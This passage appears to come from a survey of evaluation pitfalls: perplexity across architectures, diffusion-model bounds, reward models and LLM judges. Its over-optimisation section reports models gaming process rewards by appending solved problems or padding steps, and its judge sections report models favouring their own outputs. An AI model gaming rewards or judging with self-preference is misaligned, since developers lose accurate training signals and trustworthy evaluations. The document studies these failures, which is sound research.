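A model with a fixed-size state cannot reliably copy a random string that contains more bits than the state can hold. A string of L random tokens from a vocabulary of D contains L × log₂ D bits, so 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contain about 4,700 bits. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold nearly seven times as many. Jelassi and colleagues note that the large Mamba models failed even though their states could potentially have held the passages, so capacity alone does not explain the result.

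Perplexity was exact here and the tokeniser was the same, so this is a true misranking for the purpose of choosing a model for lookup or copying. Mamba was not necessarily worse overall, since Jelassi and colleagues cite work in which recurrent networks beat transformers at tracking a small changing state. Pythia may also have been a weak baseline. In *Zoology*, where every architecture had a modern training recipe, the transformers had the lowest perplexity, although that study did not include Mamba.

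Developers have largely responded by combining the two designs. Arora and colleagues found that adding selective attention to a convolutional model could close 97.4% of its gap to a transformer. According to *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), the openly available Qwen3.5 uses three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The same study had hybrid models read a text, then erased either the attention layers' memory of it or the recurrent state before asking a question. It concludes that the model cannot look up specific items in the recurrent state.

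Perplexity improves when a hybrid gets better at recall. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes adding back attention heads, the components that use information from earlier tokens, in order of their importance for retrieval. As heads were added, retrieval scores rose substantially while scores on knowledge tests barely changed, so most of the gain in perplexity probably came from tokens that require recall. Perplexity is a single average and cannot show which ability improved, so recent studies often test recall separately. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports perplexity alongside four retrieval tests, and *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) measures recall separately from text prediction.

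### Why diffusion language models report a bound

Diffusion language models adapt the idea behind image diffusion models to text. The most common type, masked diffusion, starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. This can be faster than writing one token at a time, as autoregressive models do, but it makes the probability of a finished text hard to compute.

The model can produce the same text by filling the blanks in many different orders, and the text's probability is the average over all of them. Ten tokens have 10! = 3,628,800 orders even if the model fills only one blank at a time. Researchers therefore sample some orders and average the logarithms of the probabilities. The average of the logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, so this gives a lower bound on the log likelihood, called the evidence lower bound, and hence an upper bound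 on perplexity.

Suppose there are only two orders, equally likely, and the text has probability 0.5 under one and 0.1 under the other. Its true probability is the average, 0.3, which corresponds to 1.74 bits. The bound instead averages the bits for each order, 1 and 3.32, which gives 2.16. It therefore overstates the number of bits, by an amount that depends on how much the text's probability differs between the orders.

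Perplexity is exact for an autoregressive model, but the figure for a diffusion model is an upper bound. If the bound is lower than the autoregressive model's perplexity, the diffusion model's true perplexity must be lower too, but if the bound is higher, as it usually is, the order of the two models is unknown. Comparing bounds between two types of diffusion model is also unreliable, because the gap between the bound and the true value can differ between them (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, *Generative Frontiers*, 2026). According to *SOL* (2026), many language models have no valid bound.

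*DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute an exact perplexity for many masked diffusion models. These models usually choose which blank to fill next by a fixed rule, such as taking the most confident prediction first. For a given text, the rule permits only one order. *DUEL* replays generation in that order, puts in the true token at each step, and adds up the log probabilities of those tokens.

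On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the bound for the masked diffusion model MDLM was 22.98 and the exact perplexity was 21.86, compared with 17.54 for a matching autoregressive model. The bound thus accounted for about a fifth of the apparent gap. The estimated computation a masked diffusion model needs to match an autoregressive one fell from about 16 times as much to 9 times. The difference arises because the exact calculation removes the slack in the bound and also replaces a random order with a better one, though Turok and colleagues describe it as an artefact of evaluation.

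In this case the autoregressive model still ranked first with exact scores. The bound exaggerated its lead without reversing the order.

### Generative perplexity

Many researchers avoid the bound by scoring the text that a diffusion model writes. They generate samples and compute their perplexity under another model, usually GPT-2 Large, an autoregressive model from 2019. This is generative perplexity. It reverses the usual roles, because the model under test supplies the text and a fixed model supplies the probabilities. If G is the distribution of generated texts and R is now the scoring model,

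ln generative perplexity = [H(G) + KL(G‖R)] ÷ L

The entropy term in generative perplexity is the generator's own entropy, whereas in ordinary perplexity it is the entropy of the test text and is the same for every model. A generator can therefore lower its score either by coming closer to the scoring model or by producing less varied text. Reducing the entropy by 0.3 nats per token, with no change in KL divergence, cuts generative perplexity by 26%.

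A prominent earlier result was that masked diffusion models beat autoregressive ones on generative perplexity when they used enough sampling steps. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traced this result to a fall in the entropy of the samples. At 50,000 steps, one model had an extremely low perplexity even though it wrote passages that repeated the word "lane" over and over.

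The cause was rounding. To draw a token at random, the program adds random noise to each candidate's log probability and picks the highest total, so an unlikely token is picked only when its noise is very large. The noise could not exceed 16.6 with 32-bit numbers, compared with 36.7 with 64-bit numbers, so unlikely tokens were picked too rarely. The researchers tested this explanation by capping the noise in a 64-bit program.

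| Sampling method | Entropy | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sampling (64-bit numbers) | 5.66 | 126.11 |
| Rounded sampling (32-bit numbers) | 5.17 | 31.24 |
| 64-bit numbers with the noise capped | 5.12 | 28.64 |

Each row comes from only eight samples, but the differences are very large, and the third row confirms the cause. In a larger comparison with correct sampling, masked diffusion models scored around 100, while autoregressive models trained in the same way scored below 40. The earlier ranking therefore wrongly favoured the new model family.

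The entropy in the table measures how evenly the tokens within one sample are distributed. Many papers now report it alongside generative perplexity, but it can miss a lack of variety between samples. Franca and Tong showed this with a program that repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in order. The table compares this program with real text and some of the trained models they tested on OpenWebText. Overlap measures how similar a generator's samples are to one another, and identical samples score 1. The human ratings come from 300 pairwise comparisons of 35-word openings.

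| Source | Generative perplexity | Entropy | Overlap | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.05 | 1555 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.55 | 1459 |
| List of 400 tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.00 | not rated |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.05 | 1594 |
| ELF-M (diffusion) | 22.0 | 5.20 | 0.08 | 1628 |
| Autoregressive baseline | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.05 | 1511 |
| Duo (diffusion) | 90.8 | 5.43 | 0.04 | 1451 |
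| MDLM (diffusion) | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.04 | 1406 |

The list has the highest entropy in the table and a better generative perplexity than every trained model except CoBit-M. No trained model behaves like this, but CoBit-M has a milder form of the same fault. Its samples are unusually alike, and people ranked it ninth even though it has the best generative perplexity of the 12 trained models.

For ordinary trained models, generative perplexity did better than Franca and Tong's criticism suggests. Its ranking of the 12 models correlated with the human ranking at 0.66, or 0.89 without CoBit-M. Nemotron, the language-model judge they recommend, reached 0.67 with all 12. Unlike generative perplexity, Nemotron put the token list last. The human ratings are rough, with only a few dozen comparisons per model, and people even preferred two models' output to real text.

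The same data show no sign that an autoregressive scorer favours autoregressive text. The autoregressive baseline ranked fourth of 12 by generative perplexity and fifth by human judgement, but it was the only autoregressive model in the comparison.

### Comparing diffusion and autoregressive models in 2026

Pynadath and colleagues recommend comparing generators at equal entropy. The temperature setting controls how often a model chooses less likely tokens. Small changes to it reversed the ranking of three diffusion models, even though each setting looked reasonable on its own. The researchers therefore run each model at many temperatures and plot generative perplexity against entropy, so that readers can compare the curves where entropy is close to that of real text.

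This would expose the rounding problem but would not catch CoBit-M, whose entropy of 5.39 falls within the middle half of real texts (5.37 to 5.55). Franca and Tong propose reporting several measures together: a language-model judge, entropy both within and across samples, and distances between generated and real text. As with images, those distances depend on the network that turns text into features. Changing the network moved ELF-M from second place to ninth.

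Speed is one of the main reasons to use diffusion. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, plotted generative perplexity against the rate at which each model produces text. Autoregressive models produced the best samples but were slow. Duo, a diffusion model that starts from random tokens instead of blanks and can revise its choices, did best over much of the faster range. Its samples were slightly less varied than the others, so a small part of its lead may come from lower entropy.

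Tests with correct answers avoid the need to score free text, but multiple-choice results can still depend on how probabilities are calculated. Researchers often treat the option a model gives the highest probability as its answer, and for a diffusion model they usually have only a bound on that probability. When Turok and colleagues used exact values instead, the accuracy of LLaDA-8B, a large masked diffusion model, rose on all six tests, by up to 9.7 percentage points.

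Having the model write out its answer also avoids this problem. Sahoo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Duo solved more of the problems than the autoregressive and masked diffusion models did, despite its worse reported perplexity. They conclude that perplexity is informative within a diffusion family but can mislead across families. The reported perplexities were a poor guide to performance on GSM8K. But Duo's is an upper bound, so its true perplexity could be lower, and the result doesn't show that exact perplexity would have misranked it.

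## Reward models scoring outputs unlike those they were trained on

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which of two outputs people would prefer. Developers mostly use its scores to train another model, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They also use it for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics involve the same design choices and have the same drawbacks. A reward model, like the learned translation metrics, may misjudge outputs that differ from those it was trained on.

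### Learning from pairs

The training data consist of pairs of outputs for the same prompt. A person, or a language model standing in for one, chooses the better output in each pair. The network gives every output a single number, its reward r. In the Bradley–Terry formulation, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) set out in *RewardBench 2*,

P(output 1 beats output 2) = e^(r₁) ÷ [e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)]

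and training minimises the average over all pairs of

loss = ln[1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)]

If the chosen answer has a reward of 2 and the rejected one a reward of 1, the predicted probability of the actual choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the rewards are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so training pushes the reward for the chosen answer above the reward for the rejected one.

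*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that only differences between rewards are meaningful. Rewards of 102 and 101, for example, would give the same loss as 2 and 1. If both outputs in every training pair came from the same model family, adding 5 points to the reward of every output from one family would leave the difference within each pair, and so the loss, unchanged. The training data would therefore not determine how much higher or lower one family's rewards should be than another's.

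Real training datasets usually include outputs from many models, which helps. One that Malik and colleagues used has 270,000 pairs of outputs from a wide pool of models, with GPT-4o choosing the better output in each pair. But a dataset cannot include outputs from models released after it was built, and the reward model's accuracy on those outputs is unknown until someone tests it.

### Old and new video generators

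The clearest measured failure comes from video. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tested four reward models on two sets of video pairs that people had judged. The first set contains two-second clips from generators that predate Sora, OpenAI's 2024 video model. The second contains 26,500 pairs from newer generators. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with people on which video was better, excluding ties; guessing would agree about 50% of the time.

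| Reward model | Older generators | Modern generators |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.7% | 50.2% |
| LiFT | 58.4% | 57.3% |
| VisionReward | 72.4% | 67.6% |
| VideoReward | 72.9% | 73.6% |

VideoScore, VisionReward and LiFT were trained on videos from earlier generators. VideoScore fell to chance on modern videos, but VisionReward lost only 5 points and LiFT about 1, so old training data did not always make a reward model fail on modern videos. VideoReward, the team's own model, was trained on 182,000 human comparisons of videos from 12 generators, six of them modern.

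The two test sets also differ in prompts, clip length and annotators. The team that built VideoReward collected the judgments for the modern set, which may have favoured VideoReward but is unlikely to explain why VideoScore did no better than chance.

VideoScore, like the factual accuracy metrics in summarisation, had trouble telling better outputs from worse ones within the newer generation of models. This is a different problem from scoring that whole generation too high or too low. Nobody tested whether VideoScore would rank modern generators below old ones.

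Reward models trained on modern videos still make mistakes. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tested nine video reward models on videos altered in one respect at a time. The best, VideoReward, averaged 73.3% accuracy, compared with 96.4% for people. When the order of events was shuffled, people were always right, VideoReward was right 60.8% of the time, and six of the nine models did no better than chance. Such models would probably score a new generator too low if its main advantage was more coherent motion.

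### Process reward models and long reasoning traces

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the whole. Most early ones learned from tidy, step-by-step solutions. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, however, write a long thinking trace before giving a short, orderly answer. In the trace, they try approaches, backtrack and correct themselves.

In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether older process reward models could identify good traces. They used each reward model to select the 1,000 traces with the highest average step score from 59,000 generated by Google's Gemini, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each selection. The table shows the copies' accuracy on 30 competition problems (AIME 2024), 500 easier mathematics problems (MATH500) and 198 science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

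| Who or what chose the 1,000 traces | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.7% | 68.4% | 34.8% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.3% | 67.8% | 33.3% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 13.3% | 71.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 26.7% | 73.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 33.3% | 77.0% | 39.4% |
| The same model, scoring only the final answers | 36.7% | 77.8% | 40.9% |
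| People | 33.3% | 78.8% | 41.4% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 40.0% | 84.8% | 47.5% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that existing process reward models can degrade training by choosing poor examples. This holds against the human selection, but random choice is a fairer baseline for testing whether the scores carry any information. Both Qwen reward models clearly beat random choice. Only Math-Shepherd did no better, and it trailed by just three questions on each of the two larger tests.

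The researchers blame the unfamiliar form of the traces. If they are right, the 72B model should choose better when it scores only the final answer. It did, but the gain was one AIME problem, four MATH500 problems and three science questions. ReasonFlux-PRM, which the team trained on traces, gained far more, but it also learned from GPT-4o's ratings of each step and from a separate score for the overall strategy. Familiarity with traces may therefore account for only part of its lead.

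A second test measured how well reward models find mistakes. For *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), He, Li and colleagues had people mark the faulty sections in 1,236 long traces from three reasoning models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached an F1 score of 29.2. The same reward model averages 73.5 on an older test of ordinary solutions, according to *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025). Much of the drop may come from the difficulty of the task. The older test asks only for the first error, while the new one asks for every faulty section and uses harder questions. Even the best model on the new test, GPT-4 Turbo, reached only 40.8.

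Process reward models may underrate stronger new models because of how their training data is labeled. Developers often label a step automatically by having a model continue from it several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) points out that the resulting score estimates that particular model's chance of success. If a weak model can finish from a correct but difficult step one time in eight, the step gets a score of about 0.13, even if a stronger model would succeed seven times in eight.

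*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) describes this problem in reward models trained on the outputs of Mistral, a relatively weak model. All three reward models tested still raised the accuracy of the stronger OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B above its usual 66.2% when used to choose among its answers. On the outputs of DeepSeek-Math, the reward model that scored whole solutions did worse than the process reward models.

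Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, used seven process reward models to guide Llama and Qwen models through mathematics problems. Three had been trained on outputs from Mistral and DeepSeek models. When these guided Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the results were worse than taking the model's most common answer, which the researchers attribute to unfamiliar outputs. But the two Qwen reward models, trained on Qwen outputs, improved Llama's results substantially. They were also better at finding errors in general, which seems to matter at least as much as whose outputs a reward model was trained on.

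### A preference for familiar models

Developers usually build a reward model by adapting an existing language model. For text, the best evidence that reward models give higher scores to outputs from related language models comes from Malik and colleagues. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and ranked them using reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. Reward models with the same base ranked answers from that base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than the other reward models did. The pattern remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

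This result does not depend on human ratings, because if two groups of reward models consistently place the same model's answers differently, at least one group must have an offset. But without human ratings, nobody can tell which group is closer to the truth or how wrong the other is.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models prefer particular writing styles. They took 4,800 answers by 24 language models and measured how typical each answer was of each of ten models' writing, compared with the other models in the panel. They then correlated typicality with the rewards. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings of writing style and reward model. Fein and colleagues describe this as contamination by style. The test did not control for answer quality, so some of the correlation could arise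 because certain models write better answers.

Their controlled tests are more convincing, and they suggest how an offset could arise. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A family of models that had learned to express uncertainty would therefore score too low. An older reward model favoured long-winded correct answers, while several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. A new model that writes long answers could therefore score too high or too low, depending on the reward model.

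None of these studies includes human ratings of an old and a new model family on the same prompts, so the evidence that reward models misrank whole families is much weaker than the evidence that image or translation metrics do.

### Does a benchmark score predict usefulness in training?

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to give one correct answer a higher reward than three wrong ones. To test whether the benchmark has predictive value, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly available language model. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average accuracy of their chosen answers on seven tests.

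They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Its average score on nine tests was 54.1 before this training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 answers | After training with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 2 built on Tulu, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
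| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 3 built on Tulu, with preferences reversed | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the deliberately bad reward models in the last row. Among the other 14, the correlation between benchmark score and the result of training was −0.72. The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores but barely improved the language model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found a negative correlation for top reward models on the first version of RewardBench.

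*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers one explanation, which is that benchmarks use other models' outputs, while training uses the outputs of the model being trained. This difference cannot fully explain the Tulu results, because the Llama-based reward models were also the best at choosing among Tulu's own answers at the start of training. The problem must have arisen as training changed those answers, or from some property of the rewards other than how they rank answers.

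Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the language model should share a lineage, but their experiment did not test unrelated model families. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. The researchers also left out reward models with a different tokeniser, which excluded Qwen. If such close relatives can be a bad match, unrelated families might do worse. The advice to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to one's own model, instead of using the finished reward model, is still sensible.

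### How over-optimisation differs

A reward model can also fail because training exploits its errors, as happened with translation systems tuned to metrics. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a large "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, then optimised language models against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

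For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, and α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. With α = 2 and β = 1, the gain peaks at 2.72 when d is 2.72 and is back to zero when d is 7.39. Whatever the values of α and β, the whole gain is lost at e (about 2.72) times the distance of the peak.

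In over-optimisation, the search for high rewards finds outputs that the reward model overrates. A reward model can also give the wrong score to outputs from a new model family, either too high or too low, even if nobody has optimised that family against it. The two problems overlap, since training also moves a model's outputs away from those the reward model learned from.

Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It treated GPT-4's preferences as the true score, and correcting for answer length did not prevent the fall. Liu, Liu and colleagues used human judges and found that video quality dropped markedly while VideoReward continued to give high scores. The effect of preference dataset size is less settled,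 and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no clear law for it.

### Retraining, ensembles, rubrics and checkable answers

The most direct remedy is to collect preferences on current outputs, and the best evidence that this works is VideoReward's accuracy on modern videos. Some developers now do this at large scale. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes an image reward model trained on about 5 million votes, collected up to June 2026, on pictures from more than 100 generators.

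*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeated rounds of new preferences and retraining also reduced over-optimisation in simulations with a gold-standard reward model. The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

Ensembles combine the scores of several reward models, so an output needs a high score from all or most of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that this reduces over-optimisation. Ensembles are less promising for scoring a new model family, because averaging does not remove an offset that all the members share. Members with different base models and training data might cancel some of each other's offsets, but the evidence for ensembles concerns over-optimisation rather than new model families.

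A rubric replaces one overall score with several specific requirements. The image reward model with 5 million votes does not explicitly check whether an image follows the prompt, so its developers added a score for including what the prompt asked for, another that penalises unwanted additions, and a penalty for known ways of gaming the reward. This is a good reason to use rubrics, but it is not evidence that they transfer to new model families. Each output must still be checked against the requirements, often by a prompted language model with its own biases.

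For mathematics and some programming tasks, a program can check the final answer, so the style of the output hardly matters. This check protects against a family offset but gives no credit for good reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Zou and colleagues trained a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with three kinds of reward. It solved 89.6% of MATH500 when trained with checked answers alone, 92.8% when they added scores from the older Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and 94.8% when the added scores came from ReasonFlux-PRM. So even a process reward model built for ordinary solutions seems to have helped with a reasoning model.

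Process rewards, which score each step of a solution, are easier to game than rewards based on checking the final answer. In *ScalePRM* (2025), some models reached the maximum training reward within 50 to 100 training steps without a matching improvement in mathematics. One trick was to append an unrelated problem that the model had already solved. Another was to split simple arithmetic into many small, correct steps, which lengthened one solution from 19 steps to 39. Training with a redesigned process reward eventually outperformed training with final-answer checks.

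Both of these comparisons trained Qwen-based models, so their results may not hold for other model families. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially even when the rewards were random or incorrect, while Llama and OLMo models did not. An improvement in a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that a reward is accurate, and a reward that works well on Qwen models needs a separate test on other families.

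## Language models as judges of other language models

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares the outputs of other systems. Unlike a reward model, it usually needs only written instructions, not training on human preferences. Judges are now used for much of the evaluation that once relied on BLEU, ROUGE and generative perplexity, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists further uses in reward modelling and in filtering synthetic training data. Because a judge is itself a language model, it may share habits, knowledge and mistakes with some of the models it scores but not others.

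### From a prompt to a ranking

The judge model's prompt contains the user's request, one or more answers, and the criteria for a good answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two common formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for 10 models to 4,950 for 100. Grading requires fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the developer switches to another judge.

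In pairwise comparison, the order of the answers can change which one the judge prefers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, gave each judge the same pairs of summaries in both orders. GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%, so Llama 2 was responding mostly to position. Researchers usually correct for this by running both orders and averaging the judge's probability of choosing each answer. If a judge picks answer X with probability 0.9 when X comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, X gets 0.6. Some researchers instead discard every pair for which the preference changes with the order.

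Repeating a query can also change the judge's verdict. In one experiment in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), the judge chose the first item with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 for 43% of pairs.

Researchers rank the models by averaging their grades, counting their wins, or fitting the Bradley–Terry formula. This is the same formula used for reward models, but here it assigns a strength to each model instead of a reward to each output. If model X beats model Y in 75% of comparisons, their strengths differ by ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25) = 1.10.

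### High agreement with a wrong ranking

Researchers validate a judge by checking how often it agrees with people on outputs from the models available at the time. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reports 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests with expert judgments of six models' answers. Even a judge with higher agreement can rank two models wrongly.

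Suppose models X and Y each answer 1,000 questions, and a judge marks every answer right or wrong.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 800 | 850 |
| Correct answers the judge accepts | 770 | 780 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 70 | 30 |
| True score | 80% | 85% |
| Judge's score | 84% | 81% |
| Judge's agreement with the truth | 90% | 90% |

The judge is right about 900 answers from each model, but it puts the weaker model ahead. Its mistakes about X are mostly wrong answers that it accepts, and its mistakes about Y are mostly correct answers that it rejects. The bias in a model's score is the difference between these two kinds of mistake:

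bias = share of answers wrongly accepted − share of answers wrongly rejected

This gives 7% − 3% = +4 points for X and 3% − 7% = −4 points for Y. The agreement rate is the same for both models because it counts the two kinds of mistake together. This pattern is to be expected if X is related to the judge and repeats its misconceptions, while Y solves problems that the judge cannot.

Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with an agreement rate of r can bias a model's score by as much as 1 − r in either direction. Agreement therefore guarantees the right order only for models whose true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 20 points at 90% agreement. To guarantee the order of two models 2 points apart, a typical gap between leading models, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on both.

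A language model acting as a judge can completely reverse a ranking. For example, suppose the judge itself would answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One new model gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and a second gets the same 80 right and 15 more. If the judge marks by its own answers, it gives the first model 95 points and the second only 85, because it marks a model wrong on each question that the model gets right and the judge gets wrong.

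A language model used as a judge can misrank other models. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which that model is 79% accurate, the order of the ten best models changed greatly, though it did not reverse. Most judges have an easier task, because a judge normally reads the answer it is marking and may recognise a correct solution that it would not have found itself.

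### Judges against people at WMT25

The 2025 WMT conference tested language-model judges against people on several kinds of output. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, gave the judges the same instructions as human annotators. For open-ended writing, people scored 16 models' answers to 46 requests in each of 10 languages, on a scale from 1 to 7. The other outputs were summaries of customer reviews, often in a different language from the reviews, and translations from the conference's main competition.

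The table's system-level figures are the share of model pairs that the judge ranked in the same order as people did, except for translation, where they are soft pairwise accuracy. The output-level figures are the share of pairs of answers to the same request on which the judge and the annotators agreed, counting a tie as a possible verdict.

| Task | GPT-4.1, system level | GPT-4.1, output level | Mistral 7B, system level | Mistral 7B, output level |
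|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended writing | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Summaries of reviews | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Translation | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

The strong judge ranked models well even though it disagreed with people about many single answers, the reverse of the invented example. Errors average out over many answers if they affect all models equally, but not if they favour one model.

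For open-ended writing, an accuracy of 0.95 means that about 6 of the 120 pairs were misordered. Eight of the 16 models had average human scores within a tenth of a point of each other, so people might have ordered some of those pairs differently on another day. But the pool also included some much weaker models, which any competent judge should rank last. GPT-4.1 was also one of the models tested, and people ranked it first for writing, so a preference for its own answers would not have lowered its accuracy as a judge.

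GPT-4.1 gave perfect scores to almost all the summaries from between four and nine models, so it could hardly tell good summaries apart, a problem the system-level figure does not show. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the judges' good rankings may depend on incidental properties of the text instead of the criteria in the instructions. If so, the rankings could fail for a new family of models whose quality no longer correlates with those properties.

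### Do judges prefer their own outputs?

Panickssery and colleagues were among the first to study self-preference in detail. They took 1,000 news articles from each of the XSum and CNN/DailyMail datasets and collected summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. Each model then compared its own summaries with the others, without being told who had written them.

All three models favoured their own summaries. The researchers had no human ratings of quality, but could compare the judges with each other. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both judged only on quality, the probability that GPT-4 prefers its own summary over the other's and the probability that GPT-3.5 does the same should add up to 1. The total was higher for every pair of models, so at least one judge in each pair was biased.

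The preference was strongest when the alternative was a human summary, but this is weaker evidence of bias. The human summaries in CNN/DailyMail are highlights from the news sites, which are often poor, so an unbiased judge might also prefer the models' summaries.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%, and the better a model was at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them. Copies fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths or vowel counts of texts, showed the same relationship. In another test, the researchers attached false labels to the XSum summaries, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled as their own. The labels had no clear effect on Llama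 2 or with CNN/DailyMail summaries. The researchers say the correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

#### Separating bias from quality

A model that rates its own answers highest may simply write the best answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with this by collecting human scores for the same answers. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 requests, which gave 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators scored each answer on up to six criteria, such as completeness and factual correctness, and all nine models scored them too. The researchers then fitted the regression

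judge's score = constant + β × human score + γ × (1 if the answer is the judge's own) + λ × (1 if it comes from another model in the judge's family) + error

The constant varies by judge and criterion to allow for lenient judges. γ measures self-preference, and λ is a family offset, defined as for the other metrics. In the researchers' example, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25, and two answers both have a human score of 0.5. The judge gives another model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own answer 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

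The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while the two older Claude models hardly did. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, mainly on faithfulness to the source. The Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

Self-preference was small, about the size of the 0.02 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 1. But most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, so a bias of that size is enough to determine which of two leading models ranks first.

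Noisy human scores could exaggerate the bias. If annotators don't fully recognize how much better a good model's answers are, the regression counts the difference they miss as self-preference. All three annotators gave the same score in 81% of cases, but their agreement after correcting for chance was only modest (0.28, where 1 is perfect). Such noise might explain part of the result for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models. It does not easily explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave extra credit to the weaker Claude v2. The results also held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with those of judges from other model families, and when they controlled for answer length.

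### Similar errors

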